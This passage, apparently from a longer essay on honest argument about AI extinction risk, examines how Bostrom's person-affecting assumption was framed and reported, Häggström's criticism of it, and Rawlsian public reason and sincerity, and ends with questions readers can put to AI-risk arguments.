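The full headline of Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* calls it a risk "We Have to Take". The article quotes Bostrom telling Wired's Steven Levy that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Levy objected that in the pessimists' scenario no more people are born either. Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned with that, but in his paper he asked what would be best for people who already exist. He explained this assumption as soon as Levy challenged him, but readers who saw only the slogan would have missed it.

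Four articles are too few to show how most people heard about the paper. All four mention the assumption somewhere, but neither of the two news headlines does. Bostrom didn't write the headlines, and it would be unfair to hold him responsible for every careless summary. But he did write the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan, and he could easily have qualified them without harming his work. For example, he could have written, "For people who care only about those now alive, superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery."

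Häggström thinks the stated scope makes matters worse. He calls it "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can tell anyone upset by his recommendations that they are only the results of a calculation. But every author who argues from an assumption can say this, including Bostrom in his 2003 paper on what utilitarians should do. The charge is fair only if an author leaves out the assumption when trying to persuade people and brings it back when they object. Bostrom comes close to this at the end of the paper Häggström criticizes, where he says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy and then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot.

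Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing what to study now and what to postpone. In the forum copy, Bostrom admitted that the promised impersonal analysis "might never get done". Choosing a topic is a legitimate use of values, as Douglas says, and Bostrom had already published two well-known papers from the impersonal perspective. Still, a policymaker who reads only the new paper will miss the impersonal side of his work on the subject.

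Bostrom's opponents should meet the same standard. Yampolskiy, whose article Bostrom cites, helped popularise the comparison with Russian roulette. A player who survives that game has usually gained nothing, so the comparison leaves out the cures that AI might bring. Someone who uses it without defending that omission makes the same mistake as someone who uses the surgery comparison and leaves out future generations.

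### Arguing from values that other people share

Many people who write about extinction think that future generations matter enormously, yet argue in public only from the interests of people now alive. The political philosopher John Rawls's idea of *public reason* offers a defence of this. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argues that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and the deepest questions of morality. When they decide fundamental political questions, they should therefore give one another reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. A Catholic and an atheist, for instance, can both argue for a right to medical care in terms of health and fair opportunity without first agreeing about God.

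The premise that it is better for more happy people to exist looks like the kind of belief Rawls wanted citizens not to rely on. Wanting one's children to live is a reason almost anyone can accept. On this view, a longtermist who talks to voters about their own safety shows them respect. She can also mention posterity, since Rawls thought each generation owes something to the next, but she shouldn't ask the state to act on a contested theory about creating extra lives.

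Rawls also requires sincerity, which means citizens should believe that the public reasons they give are enough to justify what they propose. Suppose Elena cares about future generations and wants the one-year delay from the earlier example, which saves more living people than it loses only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If she expects a cut of 1 point, she can sincerely defend the delay to lawmakers solely by its benefit to living people, because she believes every step of that argument and it doesn't depend on her concern for the future.

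If she expects a cut of only half a point, the delay would lose more living people than it saved. She still wants the delay for the sake of future generations, but she knows her public argument fails. She could make it seem to succeed by exaggerating the cut or by not mentioning the people who would die during the delay, but either would be dishonest. To argue honestly, she has to say that her case depends on people who don't exist yet, and accept that many lawmakers will then vote against her.

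A person can also argue from premises she doesn't share at all. Rawls calls this *conjecture* and allows it as long as she is sincere and doesn't try to manipulate anyone. In practice, she has to tell her audience that the premises aren't hers. Bostrom told his critics that the person-affecting stance wasn't his own view. He could have told the paper's readers too by adding one sentence where he explains the stance.

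The main objection to arguing from present interests alone is that people lose trust when they later discover the other values. A father who supported a ban for his daughter's sake may feel used when he learns that its sponsors were mostly thinking about other galaxies. Torres's charge that Yudkowsky and Soares concealed their motives appeals to this feeling. The father might then dismiss the sponsors' next warning, even if it is correct, and become suspicious of people who share their forecast but have no interest in space.

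His loss of trust wouldn't show that the argument for the ban was bad, and he was free to check it. But he can't check everything, and he needs to know what the speaker wants when he takes a claim on trust. Elena's views would probably come out anyway, since people who care about the far future tend to write about it. She would do better to say at the start that she also cares about future generations, but that her case for the delay doesn't depend on them. Shulman and Thornley do much the same when they admit their sympathy for longtermism and then calculate what prevention is worth to Americans alive today.

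She owes her audience more than that sentence if her other values would affect the policy later. A father who wants a year's delay and a longtermist who would gladly wait a thousand years can campaign together now, but they will disagree when the year is over. The father should know this before he helps create an agency with the power to extend the delay.

### Questions for a reader

A reader can ask these questions about any argument over AI risk, whether the author wants to stop AI or speed it up:

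- What exactly is the probability a probability of? Four people who agreed completely about the future gave answers from 5 to 30 percent, because they disagreed about which outcomes were existential catastrophes.
- What would the estimate be if the expert had read the doubtful evidence the other way? The committee's expert would have said 3 percent instead of 8, and its decision would have changed.
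- Which premise makes the danger worth accepting or not worth accepting? The executive who mentioned a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic left that premise out.
- Whose lives count, and would the conclusion change if others did too? Bostrom varied many of his assumptions but not this one.
- Does a memorable comparison hide a loss or a benefit? People who compare a launch to surgery can forget future generations, and people who compare it to Russian roulette can forget the cures.
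- Would the argument convince the person making it? If Elena expects the delay to cut the risk by half a point, her argument from present lives wouldn't convince even her.
- When would the policy end, and does the speaker want it to? The senator needed a truthful answer to know whether he was voting for a temporary ban or a permanent one.
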